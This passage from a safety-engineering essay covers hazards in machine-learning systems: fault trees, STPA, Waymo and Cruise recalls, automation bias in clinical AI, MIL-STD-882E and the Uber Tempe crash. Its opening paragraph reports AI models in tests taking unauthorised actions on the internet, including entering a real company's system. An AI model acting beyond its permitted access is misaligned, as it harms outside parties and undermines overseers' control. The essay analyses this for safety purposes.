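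The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, which suggests a common weakness in the test environments. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given it access, so an accidental connection cannot explain that case.

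### Outputs under a complete specification

One objection to a separate category is that all these outputs would be wrong under a complete specification. If the pedestrian detector had to report people at 80 metres when the car was travelling at 100 km/h, a first detection at 50 metres would be a component failure. If the hospital had asked for the chance of survival without radiotherapy, 40% would be the wrong answer for patients with fast-growing tumours. If the test instructions had limited the models to systems belonging to the exercise, entering a real company's system would have violated those instructions. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

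The objection holds for each case in hindsight, but developers rarely have such a specification in advance. Smith and colleagues cite the argument that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify a task, and might not need machine learning if they could.

The separate category helps engineers look for the problem in the right place until someone finds the missing requirement. A hospital team that treated the radiotherapy predictions as ordinary errors would probably retrain the model on newer records, with the result described above. If the team had written down the assumption that everyone would receive radiotherapy, it could have seen before deployment that the new policy broke it. A team that blamed the pedestrian detector for the country-road collision might spend months reducing missed frames when the car needed a speed restriction.

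After engineers add the missing requirement or restriction, they can record later violations as component failures or as use outside the domain. They should not use "wrong context" to excuse failing to enforce a known limit, such as Autopilot's restriction to roads without cross traffic. A hazard log entry is more useful if it includes which assumption failed and who was responsible for checking it.

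## Hazards that arise only in combination

A combination hazard has several contributions, none of which is enough to cause it alone, and removing any one of them prevents it. The contributions can include wrong outputs, correct outputs, hardware faults, gaps in a map and ordinary features of the road. ISO 21448's term "multiple-point insufficiency" is narrower because it covers only combinations of insufficiencies in different elements.

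### Coincidences, chains and conflicts

Contributions can combine in three ways:

- Coinciding errors: low sun hides a woman from the camera while a parked van hides her from the radar. Neither error causes the other.
- A chain: the detector reports an obstacle that is not there, and the planner steers into the next lane to avoid it. In that lane, a parked lorry hides a man from the camera until he is too close.
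- A conflict: two functions each do what their specification requires, but the results are incompatible.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes something close to a conflict. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict the intentions of other road users. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights drove on too early because the software determined that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The features had not caused this behaviour before the release.

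The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The corrected software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over keeping out of its way. The filing does not show whether the new predictions were accurate. If the cars were not actually blocking anyone, a wrong output also contributed, so the case was not purely a conflict.

### Minimal cut sets

Fault trees, which trace a hazard back to its basic causes, are best suited to analysing errors that coincide. The output of an OR gate occurs if any one of its inputs occurs, while the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. A cut set is a group of basic causes that together produce the hazard. It is minimal if removing any one cause would leave a group that no longer produces the hazard.

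Suppose the imaginary car brakes when either its camera or its radar reports a person. The engineers have added a glare monitor that slows the car to walking pace when the sun is low. The hazard is that the car approaches a woman in its lane at normal speed, and it has three causes:

- S: low sun hides her from the camera, in 1 of 100 encounters.
- V: a parked van hides her from the radar, in 1 of 50.
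- M: the glare monitor does not react, in 1 of 100.

All three must occur, so they are the inputs of one AND gate, and {S, V, M} is the only minimal cut set. Adding rain to the group would give another cut set but not a minimal one. If the causes are independent, the probability per encounter is

0.01 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.000002

or two in a million. If the monitor relies on the same dazzled camera and fails in half of the low-sun encounters, the probability is 100 in a million.

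### Faults and insufficiencies in one tree

The basic causes in a traditional fault tree are faults, such as a broken connector. In a component fault tree, each component has its own small tree, and engineers connect these trees in the same way as the components. In 2022, Zeller proposed the component fault and deficiency tree, which adds the insufficiencies covered by ISO 21448. Gansch and colleagues draw a tree of this kind for a perception system. Its basic events include triggering conditions, which activate a sensor's insufficiency.

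In the example, the radar's tree gets an OR gate, because either the van or a broken connector (C) can stop the radar from reporting the woman. The minimal cut sets are now {S, M, V} and {S, M, C}. The second combines a fault with insufficiencies. If the connector is broken in 1 of 1,000 encounters, the probability of the hazard rises to about 2.1 in a million.

Engineers can rank the causes by risk reduction worth, one of the measures that Gansch and colleagues discuss. A cause's risk reduction worth is the probability of the hazard divided by what that probability would be if the cause never occurred.

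| Cause | Type | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Triggering condition | Infinite |
| Glare monitor does not react | Insufficiency | Infinite |
| Parked van | Triggering condition | 21 |
| Broken connector | Fault | 1.05 |

Removing either the low sun or the monitor's weakness eliminates the hazard, because each cut set includes both. Repairing the connector prevents only the cases in which its fault completed the combination. The definition of a combination hazard therefore applies to one cut set at a time.

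In Gansch and colleagues' illustrative two-sensor example, dense traffic made a missed object about 8 times as likely, and heavy occlusion made it about 4 times as likely, compared with light traffic and unhidden objects. The two conditions together made a miss 32 times as likely because each impaired a different sensor. Heavy occlusion of a small object impaired only one sensor and made a miss about 10 times as likely.

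### Unsafe control actions

A fault tree can combine only the causes that somebody has listed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with the commands that control the system and asks when each would be unsafe. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
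2. Draw the control loops. Each has a controller, a process that it controls, the commands it issues and the feedback it receives. The controller also has a process model, its internal picture of the process and surroundings.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Work out the loss scenarios that could produce each unsafe action, such as missing feedback or an incorrect process model, and write requirements to prevent them.

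In the imaginary car, the planner is the controller and controls the car's speed through the brakes. The learned detector supplies part of the feedback the planner uses to build its process model. Leveson and Thomas's handbook for the method lists four types of unsafe control action, shown here for the braking command.

| Type | Unsafe braking command | Possible role of perception |
|---|---|---|
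| Not provided | The planner does not brake for a woman in the lane | The detector misses her until the tracker drops her path |
| Provided when unsafe | The planner brakes hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind | The detector correctly boxes a road worker behind a barrier |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner starts braking when the car can no longer stop in time | The detector finds a man in dark clothing in too few frames for quick confirmation |
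| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner releases the brakes while the woman is still in front of the car | She is too close for the camera to see, so her path disappears |

A full description of an unsafe action has five parts. For the last row, the source is the planner, the type is "stopped too soon", the command is braking, the context is a woman just ahead of the car, and the hazard is that the car moves towards her. One resulting requirement is that the planner must not treat a vanished path as proof that the lane is empty. An analyst could derive this requirement without first deciding whether the detector had failed.

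### Waymo's utility-pole recall

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. It was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h), and the alley's poles stood level with the road instead of on a kerb, according to The Robot Report. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

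1. The pole or similar object was within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the object a low damage score.
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example during a pull-over.
4. No other object stood nearby that the car would react to and avoid.

In a fault tree, this is one AND gate. The "damage score" appears to be an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do, but the filing does not define the term or specify whether a learned component produced the score.

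Only the damage score and the missing edge look like mistakes. Pulling over near a pole is ordinary, and so is having no other objects around it. A dustbin beside the pole might have prevented the crash by making the car steer clear of both. Such accidental redundancy could have hidden the weakness on many earlier trips.

By Waymo's account, correcting either the score or the map would have removed a necessary condition. In its recall of 672 vehicles, Waymo changed both, updating the software's response to poles and adding hard edges to the map where its specifications required them. Changing both is sensible because each correction can have gaps, such as a pole that mappers overlook.

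### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The crash of a driverless Cruise car on 2 October 2023 involved a chain of events. A pedestrian crossing against the signal stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's, with oncoming traffic blocking her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

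Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains why the car moved again. After a collision, one subsystem decides whether the car should pull over or stay put, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, it misclassified the collision as a side impact and ordered a pull-over. The report does not state whether any part of the subsystem was learned.

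Two commissioned investigations followed. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report with California's utilities regulator. It deals mainly with what the company told officials, and leaves the safety of the cars to engineers. The engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical cause. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both:

| Seconds from impact | Event |
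|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the Cruise car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software loses track of her, then recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
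| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The initial learned prediction, that the pedestrian would leave the car's lane in time, was correct. But the car sped up by 8 mph (13 km/h) while she was crossing that lane, and was still accelerating when the Nissan threw her back into it. According to Exponent's analysis, braking as soon as she re-entered the lane would have avoided the second collision.

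Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. This finding fits Koopman's timeline only up to the first collision. About two seconds before that collision, the predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a crash, but the software did not consider crashes between other road users.

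Several factors contributed to the dragging. The car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from the laser scanners, which helped cause the car to misjudge the impact. Her legs were visible to a camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them. Exponent also found that the car had not recognised that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

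Cruise says that its corrected subsystem would have kept the car still, so the misjudged impact was a necessary contribution to the movement. It is less certain that the position error was necessary, because Koopman says that it contributed to the movement but not that the car would have stayed still without it.

Pulling over can be the right response to a side collision, because it takes the car out of traffic. Here it was an unsafe control action of the type "provided when unsafe", because a person was under the car. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman concludes that engineers must look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects, and that the car should have waited for remote staff to approve any movement. The car stopped dragging her only because her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a general response to abnormal motion. Otherwise, it might have continued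 for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

### Synergistic sensor faults

Contributions can also combine inside a single sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* has a category for this, "synergistic faults", in which several different sources interact at the same time and produce effects that are more than the sum of their parts. It gives an example for each sensor:

- Camera: a small crack in the lens lets moisture in, and light scatters from the crack and the condensation together.
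- Laser scanner: an unbalanced scanning mechanism and fog create blind spots that keep changing.
- Radar: heat slightly deforms the housing and turns the beam, which then picks up reflections from nearby surfaces as ghost objects that shift with temperature.

An ordinary AND gate represents such cases poorly because it treats each cause as present or absent, but the crack makes the condensation more likely and changes its effect on the image. A bad enough crack could be hazardous on its own, so not every synergistic fault is strictly a combination hazard.

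The paper warns that these faults may look like ordinary variation in a scene and that diagnostic software designed for single faults may miss them. They can also fall under both car standards, since ISO 26262 covers the crack and ISO 21448 covers the condensation.

The evidence for the category is still limited. The paper derives its combinations from lists of single faults, not from reports of cars in service. Its software for adding artificial faults to recorded sensor data has 94 routines, of which nine are synergistic. The severity settings are not based on measurements of damaged sensors, so the routines can show whether a perception system is sensitive to a combination, but not how often that combination would cause a hazard.

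### Limits of component-by-component classification

Rismani and colleagues argue that existing methods examine datasets, models or single interactions separately and so miss hazards that come from the connections between them. This may explain the pole crash, though Waymo has not published its analysis. An analyst reviewing the perception system might accept a low damage score for some poles because the map keeps the car away from hard edges. Another analyst, reviewing the map, might accept a missing edge because the perception system helps the car avoid poles. Each judgement is reasonable if the other component works.

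Checking every combination by hand is impractical. The fault-injection software has 85 single-fault routines, which give 3,570 pairs and 98,770 groups of three, though many of these would be impossible or harmless.

Defenders of component-level classification can best reply that engineers do not have to check combinations by hand. Engineers build a component fault and deficiency tree from component-level entries, and software can calculate its minimal cut sets. If each entry also lists the safeguard it relies on, the analysis will find the cases where an error coincides with the failure of its safeguard. For the pole, the entry for the damage score would list the map edge as its safeguard, and the tree would combine the two. Defenders can add that Waymo and Cruise both corrected their systems by changing particular components.

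This reply is convincing for coinciding errors, as long as the entries are complete, but it is weaker for the Cruise crash. A list of the collision subsystem's errors could well have included "frontal impact reported as side impact", with the effect "car pulls over instead of staying put". That effect looks minor unless the analyst considers what might be under the car, and a person under the car is not a component error. STPA prompts analysts to consider this by requiring a context for every unsafe action.

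STPA still depends on analysts thinking of the right context, which is much easier after a crash. Rismani and colleagues tested it on three kinds of system: one that warns of infection in premature babies, one that doses insulin automatically, and image generators for storyboards. They did the analyses themselves, so their results show that the method can be applied to machine learning, but not how many hazards it would miss.

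Conflicts between functions are the hardest hazards for a component-level review to find. A team reviewing Waymo's new prediction software could have confirmed that it predicted other vehicles' movements better than before and still missed the problem with school buses. To find it, the team would have had to check every command that depended on those predictions, including those nobody had changed.

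## Hazards that pass through a human operator

Many learned components only provide advice to a person, such as a radiologist, a nurse or a driver, who decides what to do. In STPA terms, that person is a controller and the component's output is part of their feedback. The hazard depends on whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it.

### Right and wrong advice, followed or rejected

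Suppose hospital software examines chest scans and marks possible tumours for a radiologist.

| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | The software marks a tumour, and she orders a biopsy. | The software marks a tumour, but she takes it for a scar and sends the patient home. |
| **Advice wrong** | The software overlooks a tumour, and she reports the scan as clear. | The software overlooks a tumour, but she sees it and orders a biopsy. |

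The patient is in danger in the top right and bottom left cells. The other two cells are usually safe, although correct advice can still harm patients, as the accurate survival predictions did in the radiotherapy example.

The table does not show what she would have done alone. If she would have overlooked the tumour anyway, the software did not mislead her. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. They use two measures:

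- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those in which they were wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those in which they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

Here is an invented example with 200 scans:

| First answer | Advice | Scans | Final answer right | Measure |
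|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | 140 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | RAIR = 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 | RSR = 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | Not counted |

The radiologist alone gets 160 scans right, the software alone 170, and the two together 173. Let CA be the 30 scans in the second row and IA the 20 in the third. The pair does better than the software alone if

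RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

which is 15 > 12 here. Schemmer and colleagues present this as the condition for beating both the person and the software, but it covers only the software. The pair beats the radiologist alone if RAIR × CA > (1 − RSR) × IA, or 18 > 5.

The measures leave out the ten scans that she and the software both got wrong, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the software or on her own judgement in those cases. A safety engineer still has to count these scans, because the patients are in danger either way. The measures also give a missed tumour the same weight as a needless biopsy.

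Researchers have not settled on one scheme for classifying reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares several, which differ on cases where the person and the software are both wrong at first but the final answer is right. These cases count as appropriate reliance in one scheme and beneficial under-reliance in another, and a third leaves them out.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, such as by ordering a biopsy of a harmless shadow the software marked. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. These terms describe what the person does, whereas the guide words "omission" and "commission" describe a component's output.

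*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

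| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop may differ in size in a clinic, where errors could be rarer and the readers would know the product. In the experiment, experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

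Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without software that marks suspected aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the software falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect on very experienced readers.

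A warning may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

Some of the measured effect depends on how answers are scored. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, counts any trainee answer that matches a wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have given the same answer alone. Schemmer and colleagues' method of collecting a first answer is meant to solve this problem.

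### Explanations of wrong advice

Regulatory guidance has recommended that medical models explain their outputs so that clinicians can catch errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such explanations help in a randomised trial published in 2023. In the trial, 457 clinicians from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three diagnoses was. Each clinician judged two cases alone, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were marked-up images. Accuracy without a model was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

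| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations pointed to features unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could in principle have noticed that these were irrelevant. The explanations recovered about two points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial found no reliable benefit but does not rule out a moderate one.

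Schemmer and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different task. They asked 199 online participants to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with software advice that was right half the time. Highlighting the words that had influenced the software raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance did not change significantly (71.9% to 69.5%). Participants with more trust in the software accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong.

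Other kinds of explanation can make people worse at rejecting errors. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that showed only the important features. But participants who saw examples had 1.0% to 24.6% lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation.

Newer work mostly confirms these results. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that explanations have rarely helped people and AI systems complement each other as researchers expected. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are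 clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, and explanations added less than one percentage point.

Explanations therefore seem to help people more in accepting right advice than in rejecting wrong advice. An engineer should test an explanation on wrong outputs before listing it as a safeguard against a component's errors.

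### Right advice that people ignore

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, uses the term algorithmic aversion for the opposite habit of rejecting an algorithm's advice. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who were given no explanations rejected about 70% of the advice that would have corrected their answers. They had to answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them more attached to their own judgement.

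Something similar may have happened in a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and those with access to a large language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have rejected good advice, but they may also have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later randomised trial, which revealed information in stages, did find a modest improvement.

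People also learn to ignore alerts that are usually false. Suppose a hospital's software monitors 10,000 patients, 100 of whom are developing a dangerous infection. It alerts nurses to 90 of these patients and to 495 of the others. Only about 15% of its alerts are right, so a nurse who dismisses one without looking will usually be correct.

The developers now lower the alert threshold to miss fewer infections. The software finds 95 of the 100 infected patients but also raises 1,485 false alerts, so only 6% of its alerts are correct. If the nurses cannot tell correct alerts from false ones, and go from acting on 80% of alerts to acting on 50%, the number of infected patients treated falls from 72 to about 48, even though the software detects more infections.

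Relying on a component may also erode the skills that people need to check it. Physicians in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* named this loss of skill as a risk, but the study piloted an interview guide and did not measure skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports that language models can improve trainees' immediate diagnostic performance, but warns that the models may also make trainees less likely to form their own hypotheses. This is weak evidence for any particular rate of decline, but it is a reason to repeat tests of how well operators catch errors, because a result from the first month of use may not hold five years later.

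### Mode confusion and foreseeable misuse

An operator can also cause a hazard without receiving wrong advice or rejecting right advice. In mode confusion, the operator is mistaken about what the system is currently doing. In STPA's terms, the operator's process model is wrong. Suppose the driver of the imaginary car brushes the brake pedal, which switches off lane-keeping. A green symbol on the dashboard turns grey, but he does not notice and keeps his hands off the wheel. The car drifts out of its lane although every component has worked as specified.

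In the 2021 draft of ISO 21448, ISO gives this kind of confusion as an example of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which it divides into two types:

- Direct misuse could itself lead to hazardous behaviour, so it counts as a possible triggering condition. Besides mode confusion, the draft mentions a user who opens a door and unintentionally blocks a sensor's view.
- Indirect misuse stops the driver from controlling hazardous behaviour that has another cause. In the low-sun example, a driver who was reading his phone would not have caused the detector to miss the woman, but he would not have braked for her either.

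Direct and indirect misuse need different remedies. The manufacturer can prevent some direct misuse by making the interface clearer or by designing a function not to switch on in unsuitable conditions. For indirect misuse, it can have the vehicle monitor the driver's attention, but it also has to reconsider any risk estimate that assumed the driver would step in.

ISO kept both types in the 2022 edition, along with an exclusion for "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The draft's example is a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The exclusion is reasonable for rare and elaborate tricks but harder to defend if many drivers use the same cheap device, because the manufacturer can then foresee the behaviour as easily as inattention.

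### Software control categories in MIL-STD-882E

ISO 21448 treats the driver as both a possible source of hazards and a way of controlling them. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) grades software by how much independent human or technical action stands between its output and an accident. It does so because engineers can rarely determine the failure probability of a single software function, and cannot estimate it from historical data as they would for hardware.

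The table describes the five categories, with invented examples. The last column gives the criticality index for software that could contribute to a death, where 1 is the most demanding.

| Category | What the software does | Example | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no possibility of safe intervention | Emergency braking in a driverless car | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | An alarm that tells an operator to close a fuel valve | 1 |
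| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs someone or something else to complete its command, or informs critical decisions, with redundant safeguards for each hazardous condition | A proposed radiation dose that a physicist recalculates and a separate device limits | 2 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who does not need to act to avoid an accident | A maintenance forecast for a pump with an automatic cut-out | 3 |
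| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | Seat-back entertainment | 5 |

The index determines how much work the developers must do. At index 1, they analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 they can skip analysing the code, and at index 3 they can also skip analysing the detailed design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific tests, and index 5 requires none of this work. If a team does not finish the work for index 1, it must record a high risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the rest of the work or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

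Having a human operator reduces the developers' work less than the category names suggest. For accidents that could kill, moving from category 1 to category 2 does not change the index, so relying on an operator to respond to an alarm does not reduce that work. Category 3 does reduce it, but only if the safeguards are redundant and independent.

### Testing the premise that a person reduces the risk

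The radiology experiments cast doubt on whether a person who sees the advice judges independently of it. Suppose software suggests the wrong category for 50 of 1,000 mammograms. If radiologists judged those 50 as accurately as participants in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment judged mammograms with correct suggestions, they would correct about 40. At the participants' accuracy with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists would correct about 10 and very experienced ones about 23.

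That is still better than correcting none, but the radiologists also chose the wrong category for many mammograms when the software's suggestion was right. At the inexperienced group's rate, they would get about 193 of the other 950 wrong, so the radiologist and software together would make far more errors than the software alone. A difference of one category may not affect a patient's treatment, so the comparison is less alarming than it looks. But it shows that an operator with the power to block the software's errors can also block its correct outputs.

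Other evidence supports the premise. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented statements, in 6.5% of a language model's responses. They identified most of the hallucinations, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. The true rate of hallucinations may be higher than 6.5%, because the cardiologists could have overlooked some.

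The results may differ because some advice is easier for the person to check. A cardiologist can compare a statement about a scan with the written scan report, but a radiologist who doubts a BI-RADS category can only look at the same image again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* supports this explanation, reporting that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. A human operator is therefore most likely to reduce the risk when they have time, the necessary skill and a separate source of information.

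Elsewhere in the same standard, the Department of Defense puts little trust in operators. It ranks five ways of reducing risk by effectiveness, with warning devices fourth and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment last. It says developers should avoid relying on that last group alone for the two most severe classes of accident. It also notes that the table of criticality indices does not assess risk, because it only sets the minimum amount of analysis. But if a team overestimates its operators and chooses too low a category, it will analyse the software less and may miss errors that the operators will not catch.

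Slides published by NDIA, a US defence-industry association, quote a handbook rule that engineers must treat a software error in a fault tree as certain to occur unless analysis or other assurance supports a lower probability. A team could similarly assume that the operator will miss every error until tests with deliberately wrong advice show otherwise.

### Responsibility for a dismissed alert

Suppose a nurse on the imaginary ward dismisses a correct alert, and the patient dies. The software's output was correct, so it does not count as a safety-related failure under Burton's definition. An analyst who draws the system boundary around the software alone would find nothing to correct and might blame the nurse.

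But the software had raised hundreds of false alerts in the preceding weeks, so the nurse had learned to expect another. The software contributed to the hazard through those earlier alerts, most of which harmed nobody at the time. A classification applied to one output at a time will miss this contribution.

The interface may also have contributed, for example if an urgent alert looked the same as a reminder to order supplies. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by interfaces that confuse, overload or distract the user, so a carmaker following it could not treat the display as outside the system. The hospital chose the alert threshold and how many patients each nurse would look after.

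An analyst can find out how much each contributed by asking what would have happened if only that part had been different. If nurses on a ward with fewer false alerts respond to nearly all of them, the developers need to improve the software or the hospital needs to raise the threshold. If the same nurses respond to equally unreliable alerts from another device that displays them more clearly, the interface needs to be improved. If they respond on quiet days but not on busy ones, the ward needs more staff. One nurse's carelessness is a convincing explanation only if colleagues in the same conditions usually respond. The same comparison would be useful for the safety operator in the 2018 Tempe crash.

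A software supplier may still prefer a boundary that excludes the nurse, because it cannot control a hospital's staffing. This works if the supplier states how many alerts are false at each threshold and what response rate its safety claims depend on. The hospital then has to measure the actual response rate, and someone needs the authority to change the threshold or the staffing if that rate is too low.

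## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, each had a safety operator whose job was to step in when the driving software made a mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, neither the software nor the operator braked for a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, and the car killed her. Investigators recovered a detailed record of the software's outputs in the last seconds, so each one can be classified separately.

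### The last six seconds

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at about 72 km/h, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. The woman was crossing from left to right where there was no crosswalk. The software first detected her when the car was about 107 metres away.

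The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its typical goal, such as following a traffic lane, and its earlier positions (its tracking history). The table shows what the software recorded about the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Class | Predicted path | System action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (radar) | None, not in the car's path | Detects her for the first time |
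| 5.2 | 72 | Other (lidar) | Static, not in the car's path | Treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Static, not in the car's path | Drops her tracking history |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Uses her history since the last change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane | Drops her history at each change |
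| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Static, not in the car's path | Drops her history |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Uses her history since the last change |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Finds steering no longer possible and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
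| 0.02 | 63 | – | – | Disengages as the operator turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly beforehand, but mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, gives the same sequence. One passage gives the first label as "other", but the tables in both documents begin with the radar's classification of "vehicle". Neither document specifies which outputs came from learned components. The class labels probably did, but the rules on tracking history and braking look like ordinary design decisions.

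### Six design decisions

The first decision was to drop an object's tracking history whenever its class changed. Uber's software detected the woman almost continuously, but each time it relabeled her, it discarded the history it relied on to track her. Even when a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would follow the left lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles there.

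The software also assigned no goal to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It had a pedestrian class and could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

The third decision, which Uber called action suppression, delayed emergency braking by one second. Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres caused by false alarms. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the delay, it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert them when the delay began.

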